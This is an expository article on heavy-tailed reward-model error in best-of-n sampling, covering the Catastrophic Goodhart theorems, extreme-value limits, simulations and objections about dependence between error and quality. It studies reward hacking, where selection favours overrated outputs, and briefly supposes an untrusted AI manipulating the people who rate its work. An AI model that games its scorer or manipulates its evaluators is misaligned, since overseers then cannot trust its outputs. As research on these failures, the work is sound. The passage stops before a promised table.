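# Heavy-tailed reward-model error and best-of-n selection

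## Picking the highest-scoring output: the setting and the statistics

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's output without retraining it. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives only the answer with the highest score. The scoring model makes mistakes, so an answer can get the highest score because it is good or because its score is too high. Which happens more often depends partly on how common very large errors are, which statisticians describe by the tail of the error's distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the tail is heavy enough and the error is independent of quality, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than outputs chosen without looking at the scores. Researchers disagree about whether real language models come near that case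 and whether the tail is the right thing to look at.

### The procedure and its uses

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Draw n responses to one prompt, independently, from a language model.
2. Score each response with a reward model, a function that turns a prompt and a response into a number.
3. Return the response with the highest number.

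The n responses are the candidates, and the language model that generates them is the reference model. Because no candidate depends on another, a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once, so the method uses n times the computation of a single response without taking n times as long. When the candidates already exist, people call the same operation reranking.

The earliest paper that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites for the strong results of best-of-n selection is by Stiennon and colleagues, from 2020. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits Cobbe and colleagues with the standard form for mathematics, generating many solutions and ranking them with a learned verifier. The survey also notes that more samples raise the chance that the pool contains a correct answer but do not ensure that the selection finds it.

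*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, describes running several copies of an agent on the same task. The same model then compares the attempts in pairs, and the attempt with the highest average preference is selected. NVIDIA trained no separate reward model for this. With five attempts per task, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 62.7% to 71.9%. With three attempts, accuracy on the web-research test BrowseComp rose from 71.5% to 79.8%, about 70% of the gain a perfect selector would have made from the same attempts. On three software-engineering tests, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

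OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a setting for one to four attempts at a cloud task, which OpenAI's *Command line options* labels "best-of-N". A person can choose among these attempts. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes an OpenAI announcement that invites users to explore the solutions and pick the best one.

Researchers who test learned reward models usually draw more candidates than this. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses 16, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses pools of 8 to 128. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), accuracy with some reward models levelled off or dropped at large n.

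Developers also use reward models to select outputs during training, in a method called rejection sampling. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, they generate completions for many prompts, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the top ones. A textbook from Manning lists this among the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind. Completions selected because the reward model overrated them then become training data for the next model.

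### Training a reward model from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to score answers consistently. In the standard method, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, an annotator or a prompted language model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as preferred. Developers typically build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The score is the number at the response's final token.

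The Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A wins. A gap of 1 in A's favour means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the preferred response's score rises further above the other. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally change the parameters most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

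Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for its own reward model. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable across prompts. This does not affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

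The reward model in *OR Else* is small, with about a million trainable parameters on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model. After three passes over 8,000 training pairs, it ranked 60–61% of those same pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models do better, but the data limit them too. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the reward model may learn to recognize format or coarse refusals and miss subtle questions of truth.

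### Score, true quality and error

The theory of best-of-n needs a way to write down these mistakes. Let U be the score that the reward model gives an output, and V the output's true quality, meaning how good it is by the standard that the score is supposed to track. In experiments V is usually correctness or the score of a stronger judge. The error X is the difference, so that

U = V + X.

A reward model ordinarily gives the same text the same score every time, so the randomness comes from sampling the output. "The distribution of X" therefore describes how the error X varies across the outputs that the reference model produces for a prompt.

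The equation is true by definition, because X is defined as U minus V. But it assumes that true quality is a single number in the same units as the score, and the scale chosen for V can change whether the error seems to depend on quality. Suppose that V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the reward model gives correct answers 3 on average and wrong answers 1. Then the error averages 2 among correct answers and 1 among wrong ones, so it seems to depend on quality. If V is instead 2 for a correct answer, the error averages 1 in both groups.

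Besides the equation, Kwa and colleagues' theorems about selecting high scores assume that X and V are independent, so knowing an output's quality gives no information about its error. Kwa and colleagues write that this assumption "seems to be violated in practice".

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) for large x. In a light-tailed distribution, the tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed, with the exponential as a borderline case. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the tail falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0.

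The standard example of a heavy tail is a power law, P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x above 1. The tail index, which measures how slowly the tail falls, can be given as the exponent a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail. Extreme-value theory often uses 1/a instead and calls it the shape. With a = 2, a draw exceeds 10 once in 100 times and exceeds 20 once in 400. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chances are about one in 22,000 and one in 485 million. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal, is also heavy-tailed, though its tail eventually falls faster than any power law's.

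Kwa and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition for their result about high scores. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

The 2 appears because the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a large x is nearly twice the chance that a given one does. If the sum exceeds x no more often than that, then a large sum almost always comes from one huge draw and an ordinary one. Wealth behaves roughly like this. If two strangers own a hundred million dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. By contrast, two people with a remarkable combined height are probably both tall. For the exponential distribution, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because there are many ways for two moderately large draws to add up to a large sum.

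Power laws and the lognormal are subexponential, and it takes some effort to construct a heavy-tailed distribution that is not. However, some statisticians use "subexponential" for tails that fall at an exponential rate or faster, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

In best-of-n, the score U is the sum of an output's quality and the reward model's error. If the error is subexponential and quality has a much lighter tail, a very high score most likely combines a huge error with ordinary quality.

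### How fast the highest score grows

Best-of-n selects the output with the highest of n scores. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, or extreme-value theorem, describes the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, shifted and rescaled by amounts that may depend on n, converges as n grows to a distribution that is not a single point, then that distribution belongs to one of three families. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) apply the theorem to reward-model scores in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

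- **Gumbel.** This is the limit for the normal and exponential distributions. Their maximum creeps upward as n grows, and it becomes fairly predictable relative to its size.
- **Fréchet.** This is the limit for power laws. The maximum grows like a power of n, and its scatter grows just as fast, so a single draw can dwarf all the others.
- **Weibull.** This limit arises for distributions with a finite ceiling, such as the beta distribution, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The maximum closes in on the ceiling.

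Heavy-tailed does not mean the same as Fréchet. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, yet its maxima have the Gumbel limit.

The expected maximum grows at different rates for the three distributions. A single draw averages 0 for the standard normal distribution, 1 for the exponential and 2 for the power law in this table.

| Distribution | Best of 5 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
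| Standard normal | 1.16 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Power law, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 56 |

The maximum of n draws grows roughly like √(2 log n) for the normal distribution, log n for the exponential, and n^(1/a) for a power law with exponent a, which is √n here. Increasing n a hundredfold therefore multiplies the power law's maximum by ten but adds only about 4.6 to the exponential's. The normal formula is only a rough guide at practical sizes. For 16 draws it gives 2.35, well above the true average maximum of 1.77.

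*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) also describes the benefit of best-of-n as the mean of one sample plus a gain from variance that grows with the number of samples. There, a verifier scores every attempt, and the gain is in the quantity of interest. With an imperfect reward model, the table gives the growth of U or X, and the growth of V must be worked out separately.

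### The winner's curse

In an auction where each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest bidder tends to have overestimated its value and so overpays. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply this winner's curse to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent of quality and average zero over all candidates. Raising one candidate's error while holding everything else fixed raises its chance of winning. Candidates with large positive errors therefore win more than their share, and the average error among winners is above zero.

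The same argument works for quality. If a candidate's true quality rises and its error stays the same, its chance of winning also goes up. So when quality and error are independent, the winner is on average both overestimated and better than a random draw, for any n above 1. The argument doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and it fails when error tends to change with quality.

Suppose, for example, that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the score, then has standard deviation √2, and the best of 16 has an expected score of 1.77 × √2, or about 2.5. By symmetry, quality and error each contribute half of this. The winner's score therefore exceeds its quality by about 1.25 on average, but the winner is still about 1.25 standard deviations better than the average candidate.

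If the reward model is much worse, with an error of standard deviation 3, the winner's expected score rises to about 5.6, of which only 0.56 is quality. The score is ten times too high, but selection has still improved quality. With 1,000 candidates the gain in quality would be about 1.02. Under these assumptions, expected quality is the same fraction of the expected winning score for every n, so it keeps rising as n grows, however poor the reward model is. This result depends on the normal distribution and can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

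Researchers have taken three positions on what decides the outcome. Kwa and colleagues emphasize the tail of the error, and their limit result covers heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality. Yano and colleagues focus on how the scores of correct and incorrect answers differ, which is a form of dependence between error and quality. Kwa and colleagues also consider dependence the likely reason quality fell in earlier experiments, even though the reward models in their own tests looked light-tailed. Khalaf and colleagues take the imperfect score as given and study how many candidates to draw and how hard to select among them.

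## The case that heavy-tailed error makes the top score uninformative

When quality and error are both normally distributed, a higher score always means a better answer on average, even if most of the score is error. When the error is heavy-tailed, expected quality may rise with the score only up to a point, then fall back towards the reference model's average. The candidate with the highest score can therefore be a worse choice than one with a lower but still good score.

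Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas made the argument in May 2023 in two forum posts, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The titles refer to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example was a plan to get safety research from an untrusted AI system by sampling many documents, having people rate them, and keeping one with a very high rating. V is the document's true value and X is the raters' error. Kwa and colleagues published the theorems in 2024, along with related results about training with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

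The argument assumes only that the reward model's error is random, independent and heavy-tailed. It applies even if the reward model is unbiased and accurate on nearly every output, and even if nothing steers the language model toward the reward model's flaws.

### What a better answer gains from a high threshold

Suppose only answers with scores above a threshold t pass. An answer of quality v passes if its error X exceeds t − v. If error is independent of quality, an answer of quality 0 passes with probability P(X > t), and an answer one unit better passes with probability P(X > t − 1). Selection can favour the better answer only to the extent that these two probabilities differ.

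With standard normal error, the better answer is about 110 times as likely as the worse one to pass a threshold of 5, and about 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. With exponential error of mean 1, the factor is 2.7 at every threshold. With a power law of exponent 2, it is 1.56 at a threshold of 5, 1.23 at 10 and only 1.02 at 100. At a threshold of 100, an answer passes because its error is huge, and huge errors are equally common for good and bad answers.

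According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a high score combines fairly large amounts of quality and error when their tails are lighter than exponential, but comes almost entirely from one of the two when their tails are heavier. For tails that fall like e^(−x^c), the change occurs at c = 1.

Better training of the reward model does not necessarily remove the problem. If every error becomes ten times smaller and the error is exponential, the advantage of an answer one unit better rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. With power-law error, the advantage at a threshold of 100 is still a factor of 1.02, although it takes more candidates to reach such a score. For exponent 2, drawing a hundred times as many candidates brings back errors of the old size.

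### The same effect in noisy measurements

Long before language models, statisticians studied this effect by asking how far one extreme observation should move an estimate. In best-of-n, the observation is the score and the quantity being estimated is true quality. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) credits Dawid with publishing conditions in 1973 under which the estimate returns to its value before the observation. According to *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (2026), O'Hagan showed in 1979 that this rejection of the observation happens with Student's t noise but not with normal noise. Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails, whose exponent is its number of degrees of freedom.

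In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) gives the example of a government that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. If every trial adds normal noise with standard deviation 1, an intervention's expected quality is half its measured result, as in the earlier example with normal error.

Neyman then lets the amount of noise vary between trials. Its standard deviation follows a lognormal distribution, between 1 and 3 for most trials but higher for some, and nobody knows which trials are the noisy ones. In this case, the intervention's expected quality peaks at 0.57, about the 72nd percentile, when the measured result is about 2.8. For higher results it falls and does not rise again, because a result as high as 10 mostly shows that the trial was very noisy.

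In this example, each trial's noise is normal, and the heavy tail comes from mixing trials with different noise levels. So a reward model could have heavy-tailed error overall even if its errors were normal on each type of answer, if the types differed enough in how hard they are to score.

### The two theorems

Theorem 5 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* covers heavy-tailed error. It has four conditions:

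- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞. Answers that pass a very high threshold are therefore, on average, about as good as a random answer.

The last condition requires the tail of quality to be lighter than the tail of error by somewhat more than a factor of t. If quality is normally distributed, the condition holds for every heavy-tailed error, because the normal tail falls faster than any exponential. The condition can fail when quality is also heavy-tailed.

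Theorem 6 gives the opposite result for light-tailed error, under three conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Under the conditions of Theorem 6, E[V | X + V > t] → ∞ as t → ∞. Normal error meets the second condition, but exponential error does not, because the ratio in that condition is the same at every t. The theorem's only requirement on the tail of V is that V has no upper bound. Even if good answers become rare much faster than large errors do, a high enough threshold raises the average quality of the answers above it to any desired level, though the threshold may have to be extremely high.

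"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to average quality. Selection can do worse than random only if error and quality are dependent, because when they are independent, a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one.

### Why Theorem 5 is true

Kwa and colleagues prove Theorem 5 by calculating the average quality of the answers that pass. The weight of answers of quality v in this average is how common they are times their chance of passing, P(X > t − v). Kwa and colleagues compare that chance with P(X > t), the chance for an answer of quality 0.

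The possible values of v fall into four regions. Their boundaries depend on a function h(t), which goes to infinity as t grows, but so slowly that the error's tail hardly changes over a distance of h(t). In one of the paper's illustrations, t is 25 and h(t) is 4, so the boundaries are −4, 4 and 21.

- **Below −h(t).** Answers this bad are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the others to pass. Their effect on the average disappears as h(t) grows.
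- **Between −h(t) and h(t).** As t grows, this region comes to hold nearly all of the reference model's outputs. The error's tail is so flat here that every answer has almost the same chance of passing, so selection leaves the mix of good and bad answers as it was.
- **Between h(t) and t − h(t).** An answer in this region passes only if quality and error are both fairly large. For subexponential error and a sufficiently light tail of quality, a large sum very rarely arises in this way. The proof shows that the probability is small even compared with P(X > t)/t. Quality is below t in this region, so multiplying by it still leaves a negligible contribution.
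- **Above t − h(t).** These answers are so good that they reach the threshold with little or no help from error. They are rare, but each has a quality of about t or more, so a few of them could lift the average. The condition with t^p rules this out.

The total probability of passing is close to P(X > t). Dividing by it leaves only the contribution of the second region, where the average approaches E[V].

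The factor t^p matters because if P(V > t) / P(X > t) merely went to 0, exceptional answers would become a vanishing share of those that pass, but their quality would grow with t, so their contribution to average quality could stay large. A footnote in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* relaxes the condition slightly. For example, the tail of quality may equal the tail of the error divided by t · log² t, which is a little more than a factor of t but eventually less than t^p for any p > 1.

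The proof of Theorem 6 is much shorter. For any level c, an answer of quality below c needs an error greater than t − c to pass, while an error greater than t − c − 1 is enough for an answer of quality above c + 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to the smaller one, so the share of passing answers with quality below c goes to zero. This holds for every c, so the average quality of passing answers grows without bound.

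### From a threshold to the best of n

The theorems are about a random answer that scores above a fixed threshold. In best-of-n, the second-highest score serves as the threshold instead.

*On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (Balcıoğlu and Gürerk, 2022) states a standard lemma. Given the value of one ranked observation in a sample, the observations above it behave like independent draws from the original distribution, restricted to values above it. So if the second-highest of n scores is s, the highest is distributed like a single score drawn from the reference model, given that it exceeds s. The candidates are independent, so the other scores provide no further information about the winner's quality, and that quality is distributed like V given U > s.

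Write g(t) for E[V | U > t], the quantity in the theorems, and S for the second-highest score. Then

E[V of the winner] = E[g(S)].

This holds for every n of at least 2 if scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. On average, a fraction 2/(n + 1) of the reference model's outputs would score above S, which is about 12% for 16 candidates, 2% for 100 and 0.2% for 1,000.

If scores have no upper bound, S goes to infinity as n grows, and the theorems extend to best-of-n selection. Under the conditions of Theorem 5, g stays bounded and approaches E[V], so the winner's expected quality also approaches E[V]. Under the conditions of Theorem 6, g never falls below E[V] and grows without bound, so the winner's expected quality does as well.

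The formula also shows roughly how strong selection must be for the limit of g to matter. If g is still rising at the score that separates the top 12% from the rest, a theorem about its limit is little help in predicting the result of best-of-16.

### Growth, plateau or return to the average

Neither Theorem 5 nor Theorem 6 covers exponential error. The ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) distinguishes all three cases. As t grows, it goes to 0 for normal error, stays at e^(−λ) for exponential error of rate λ, and goes to 1 for power-law and lognormal error.

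When the error is exponential with rate λ, an answer of quality v below the threshold t passes with probability e^(−λ(t − v)) = e^(−λt) · e^(λv). The threshold affects only the first factor, which is the same for every answer, so selection reweights each quality v by e^(λv) however high the threshold is. If V is normal, this reweighting shifts its distribution up by λ·Var(V) without changing its shape. The formula doesn't apply to answers with quality above t, but they are too rare to matter. As the number of candidates grows, the gain in quality therefore levels off at λ·Var(V).

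For standard normal quality, the expected quality of the winner develops as follows. A random draw averages 0.

| Error | Limit of the ratio | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | For still larger n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 | Grows without limit |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stays at 1 |
| Power law, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 | Returns to 0 |

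The normal and exponential errors in the table have the same variance, so the difference between their rows comes entirely from the shape of the distribution. That difference is modest with 16 candidates but more than a factor of two with 1,000. With exponential error, the first 16 candidates give nearly all of the possible gain. The power law has infinite variance, so its row can't be compared directly with theirs, but it shows the characteristic rise and fall. The winner's expected quality peaks at roughly 0.75 with about eight candidates, and almost all of that gain is lost by 1,000.

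With this power-law error, a candidate's expected quality can fall as its score rises. It is about 1.0 at a score of 4, 0.58 at 6, and 0.31 at 10. With the normal error, the expected qualities at those scores would be 2, 3 and 5.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a matching classification directly for best-of-n when quality is bounded. They classify errors by the slope of the error's log density far out in the tail. If the log density falls ever more steeply, as for normal error, the winner's expected quality approaches the upper bound. If the slope approaches a negative constant, expected quality approaches a plateau, and if the slope approaches zero, expected quality returns to the mean. The plateau depends on the same reweighting by e^(λv). Suppose 30% of answers are correct, with quality 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Exponential error of rate 1 multiplies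 the odds of a correct answer by e, so accuracy levels off at 54% as the number of candidates grows.

Many real measures of quality have a maximum. For example, an answer can't be better than fully correct. Theorem 6 doesn't apply to these measures because it assumes that V has no upper bound. In Gui and colleagues' counterpart for bounded measures, selection reaches the best quality available.

### Quality can have a heavy tail too

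A heavy-tailed error does not by itself make the top score useless. If quality and error are independent and have the same distribution, with a finite mean, then by symmetry the expected quality is half the score, as in Neyman's normal example. It therefore keeps growing with the score however heavy the tails are. Fabien Roger, commenting on Neyman's post, likewise found in simulations with several distributions that the top results could be trusted when the signal had a fatter tail than the noise, but were worthless when the noise had the fatter tail.

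Suppose quality and error follow power laws with exponents a_V and a_X, where a larger exponent means a lighter tail, and a_V is above 1 so that mean quality is finite. The ratio in Theorem 5's last condition is then proportional to t^(p − (a_V − a_X)). It goes to 0 for some p above 1 exactly when a_V − a_X is greater than 1, so it is not enough for quality's tail to be slightly lighter than the error's.

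The reason is again that exceptional answers are rare but each adds a lot to the average. When a_V is larger than a_X, the share of passing answers whose quality reaches the threshold t is about t^(−(a_V − a_X)), and each has a quality proportional to t. Their contribution to the average is therefore proportional to t^(1 − (a_V − a_X)). As t grows, this contribution shrinks if a_V − a_X is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and grows if it is below 1.

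The next table shows this calculation for an error with exponent 2, where quality and error both have a minimum of 1. The share is the fraction of passing answers whose quality alone exceeds the threshold, and the gain is the amount those answers add to average quality.

| Exponent of quality | Share at threshold 100 | Gain at threshold 100 | Share at threshold 10,000 | Gain at threshold 10,000 |
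| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 11 | 15 | 1 in 101 | 165 |
| 3 | 1 in 101 | 1.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 1 in a million | 0.014 |

Scores near 100 take about 10,000 candidates in this setting, and scores near 10,000 take about 100 million.

In the row for exponent 2.5, expected quality grows tenfold between the two thresholds, so selection improves by that measure. At the higher threshold, though, 100 out of 101 winners are ordinary answers with a huge error, and the average is high only because the remaining one is extremely good. A user who asks one question would almost always get an ordinary answer. Someone who runs the procedure many times and profits from rare successes, as in a search for new drugs, might be happy with it. The expected value in Theorem 5 is therefore not the only reasonable test of whether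 a top score is informative.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if quality has the heavier tail by a sufficient margin, Theorem 5 applies with X and V exchanged, so the winner has an average error and selection raises only quality. Kwa and Thomas wrote that they did not know which kind of tail real quality has, and concluded that the safe course is to make the error light-tailed. That is sound advice for someone who can choose the scoring method, but with an existing reward model, the outcome depends on the tail of quality as well as the tail of the error.

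### What happens at finite n in simulations

A limit theorem does not give the number of candidates at which the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with artificial distributions, drawing quality and error independently and adding them to get the score. They varied n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials.

In the simulation, quality was either normal or Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The error was normal, Student's t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, lognormal, or Lévy. Except in the Lévy case, the error had a standard deviation of 1 and made up only a fifth of the score's variance. The correlation between score and quality was then about 0.89, which is very good for a reward model by ordinary standards.

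With normal error, the winner's quality rose throughout for both quality distributions. In five of the six combinations of Student's t or lognormal error with those distributions, quality rose at first and began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for quality, quality peaked at around 100,000 candidates and then declined, according to the paper's caption. The stated maximum was 65,536 candidates, so either the range or the position of the peak is inexact.

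The Lévy distribution has a power-law tail with exponent 1/2, so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean. With Lévy error, the quality of the top-scoring draw never rose significantly above that of a random draw. The largest error among n draws grows roughly like n², so even a small pool is likely to contain an error larger than any difference in quality.

The experiment supports the main prediction that a reward model with a high overall correlation can still fail on the highest-scoring responses. But with only 100 trials and a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the exact positions of the peaks are uncertain.

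One of the simulated declines, with lognormal error and quality following Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, also cannot be the limit that Theorem 5 describes. The lognormal tail eventually falls faster than the t distribution's power-law tail, so quality has the heavier tail and the theorem's last condition fails. For large enough n, the winner's expected quality must therefore rise again, without limit. The decline happens at intermediate scores, where the error is still the more common source of extremes. Expected quality can therefore peak and decline at practical values of n even when it later rises without limit.

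Gui and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations, with n up to 512 and 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination of settings. Quality was uniform between two bounds, and they tested six levels of correlation between score and quality. With normal error, the selected candidate's quality rose with n. Laplace error, which has exponential tails, never produced a clear decline. Student's t error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a clear decline at all six correlations. A higher correlation moved the peak to a larger n and made the decline smaller, but did not eliminate it.

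With 10 degrees of freedom the results were mixed, and with 30 quality kept rising up to n = 512. Both errors are heavy-tailed, and the theorem predicts a full return to the average for both, but the return is very slow. For Student's t error with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At 512 candidates, this factor is about 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30. Halving the remaining gain takes about six times as many candidates with 2.5 degrees of freedom, and about a billion times as many with 30.

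## The case that dependence between error and quality decides the outcome

Theorems 5 and 6 cover errors that affect good and bad answers alike, but some errors depend on quality. For example, when an answer gets a high score by sounding more certain than it should, its overconfidence both raises the reward model's error and lowers the answer's quality. Such dependence can ruin selection even when every tail is light, and critics of the tail argument think it is a more likely cause of failure than heavy tails.

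### The objection and the authors' reply

Leo Gao, who had led an earlier study of reward-model overoptimization, objected in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* He thought catastrophic failure was much more likely to come from error that depends on quality than from independent, heavy-tailed error.

A longer review on the same page calls independence between error and quality implausible. The reviewer argues that people choose a measure because it works in the situations they know, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but if the proposal were written with superhuman skill at manipulation, the expert's rating would no longer reflect the merit of the work.

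Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption. Other researchers had already shown how pursuing one goal can damage another, and Kwa and Thomas wanted to show that selection can fail even without such a conflict. They also defended independence as a toy model. Some properties of a plan raise its rating because they make the plan better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise it for no good reason. If the latter have little effect on quality, error and quality are roughly independent.

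The post itself gives a reason to doubt that error and quality are independent. More complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world, for better or worse, and are also harder to evaluate, so their quality and their error would both vary more. A year later, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024) presented results that don't assume independence, but they apply to training with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. One of its authors wrote in the comments that the assumption is still needed for best-of-n, is "pretty unrealistic", and can't be weakened in any obvious way.

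### Unbiased, light-tailed error can still fail

The assumption that error is independent of quality can't be weakened to require only that the error average zero and have a light tail at every level of quality, while its spread varies. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers have no error.

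If every answer had this normal error, Theorem 6 would guarantee unlimited gains. In the counterexample, an answer can pass a very high threshold either by being extraordinarily good or by being ordinary and having a large error. Nearly all the answers that pass are ordinary, because the error has twice the standard deviation of quality.

The limit of expected quality is 1. Kwa and colleagues give it as 0, the same as for a random draw. Among the ordinary answers, better ones still need a smaller error to pass, and with normal error this advantage grows with the threshold. An answer of quality 1 is about 12 times as likely as an answer of quality 0 to pass a threshold of 10, and about 140 times as likely to pass a threshold of 20. As the threshold rises, the answers that pass are therefore concentrated near 1, the top of the range. The counterexample still refutes the proposed theorem, because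 scoring the best answers more accurately caps a gain that would otherwise be unlimited.

The limit is 0 only if the spread of the error peaks at average quality, as it does when the error of an answer of quality v has standard deviation 2/(1 + v²). If the noisy answers are instead those with quality between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes how an unbiased scorer can produce even worse results. The scorer makes large errors on bad answers, and these errors are equally likely to be positive or negative and grow as the answers get worse. For example, suppose quality is standard normal, answers of quality 0 or more have no error, and an answer of quality v below 0 has an error of +v² or −v² with equal probability. The error then averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail falls exponentially.

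Among the answers that score above 2, average quality is about 0.8. About one answer in 1,500 scores above 6, and the average quality of this group is −3.3, because nearly all of them are terrible answers with a large positive error. Average quality keeps falling as the threshold rises further.

### Dependence can make heavy tails harmless

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested looking at elliptical distributions, in which equally likely combinations of quality and error form ellipses. One way to construct such a distribution is to draw quality and error as independent normal variables, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and multiply both by the same random factor R. For any given R, expected quality at a given score is a fifth of that score. This fraction doesn't depend on R, so it holds at every score, however heavy-tailed R makes the two variables.

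Suppose that R is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality and error are then both heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is lighter by more than Theorem 5 requires. If quality and error had these same distributions but were independent, the winner's expected quality would return to the average as n grows. With the shared factor, the winner's expected quality grows without limit. The two cases differ only in the dependence between quality and error, since the tails are the same and the correlation is zero in both.

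The shared factor resembles the case of complicated plans, which have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. Kwa and Thomas listed this kind of dependence as a reason to doubt their assumption, but it might help.

### Strong, weak and benign outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that when the error is independent of the true goal, the tail of the error determines which form occurs.

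Independent error can't make the winner worse than a random draw. It can still be harmful in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense, which concerns the correlation between the measure and the goal as selection becomes stricter. That correlation can turn negative while quality is still above average, as in the earlier example with power-law error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and add a benign outcome, in which selecting on the measure keeps serving the goal. When quality and error are jointly normal, the expected quality of an answer with score u is

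E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U) · (u − E[U]),

where Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X). Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for quality that varies more than the error. The fraction is then positive for any correlation between the two, so dependence changes the size of the gain but not its direction.

The formula also holds when the error varies more than quality. In that case, the fraction is negative and selection lowers quality if Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). The next table gives the winner's expected quality for Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 4. A random draw has an expected quality of 0.

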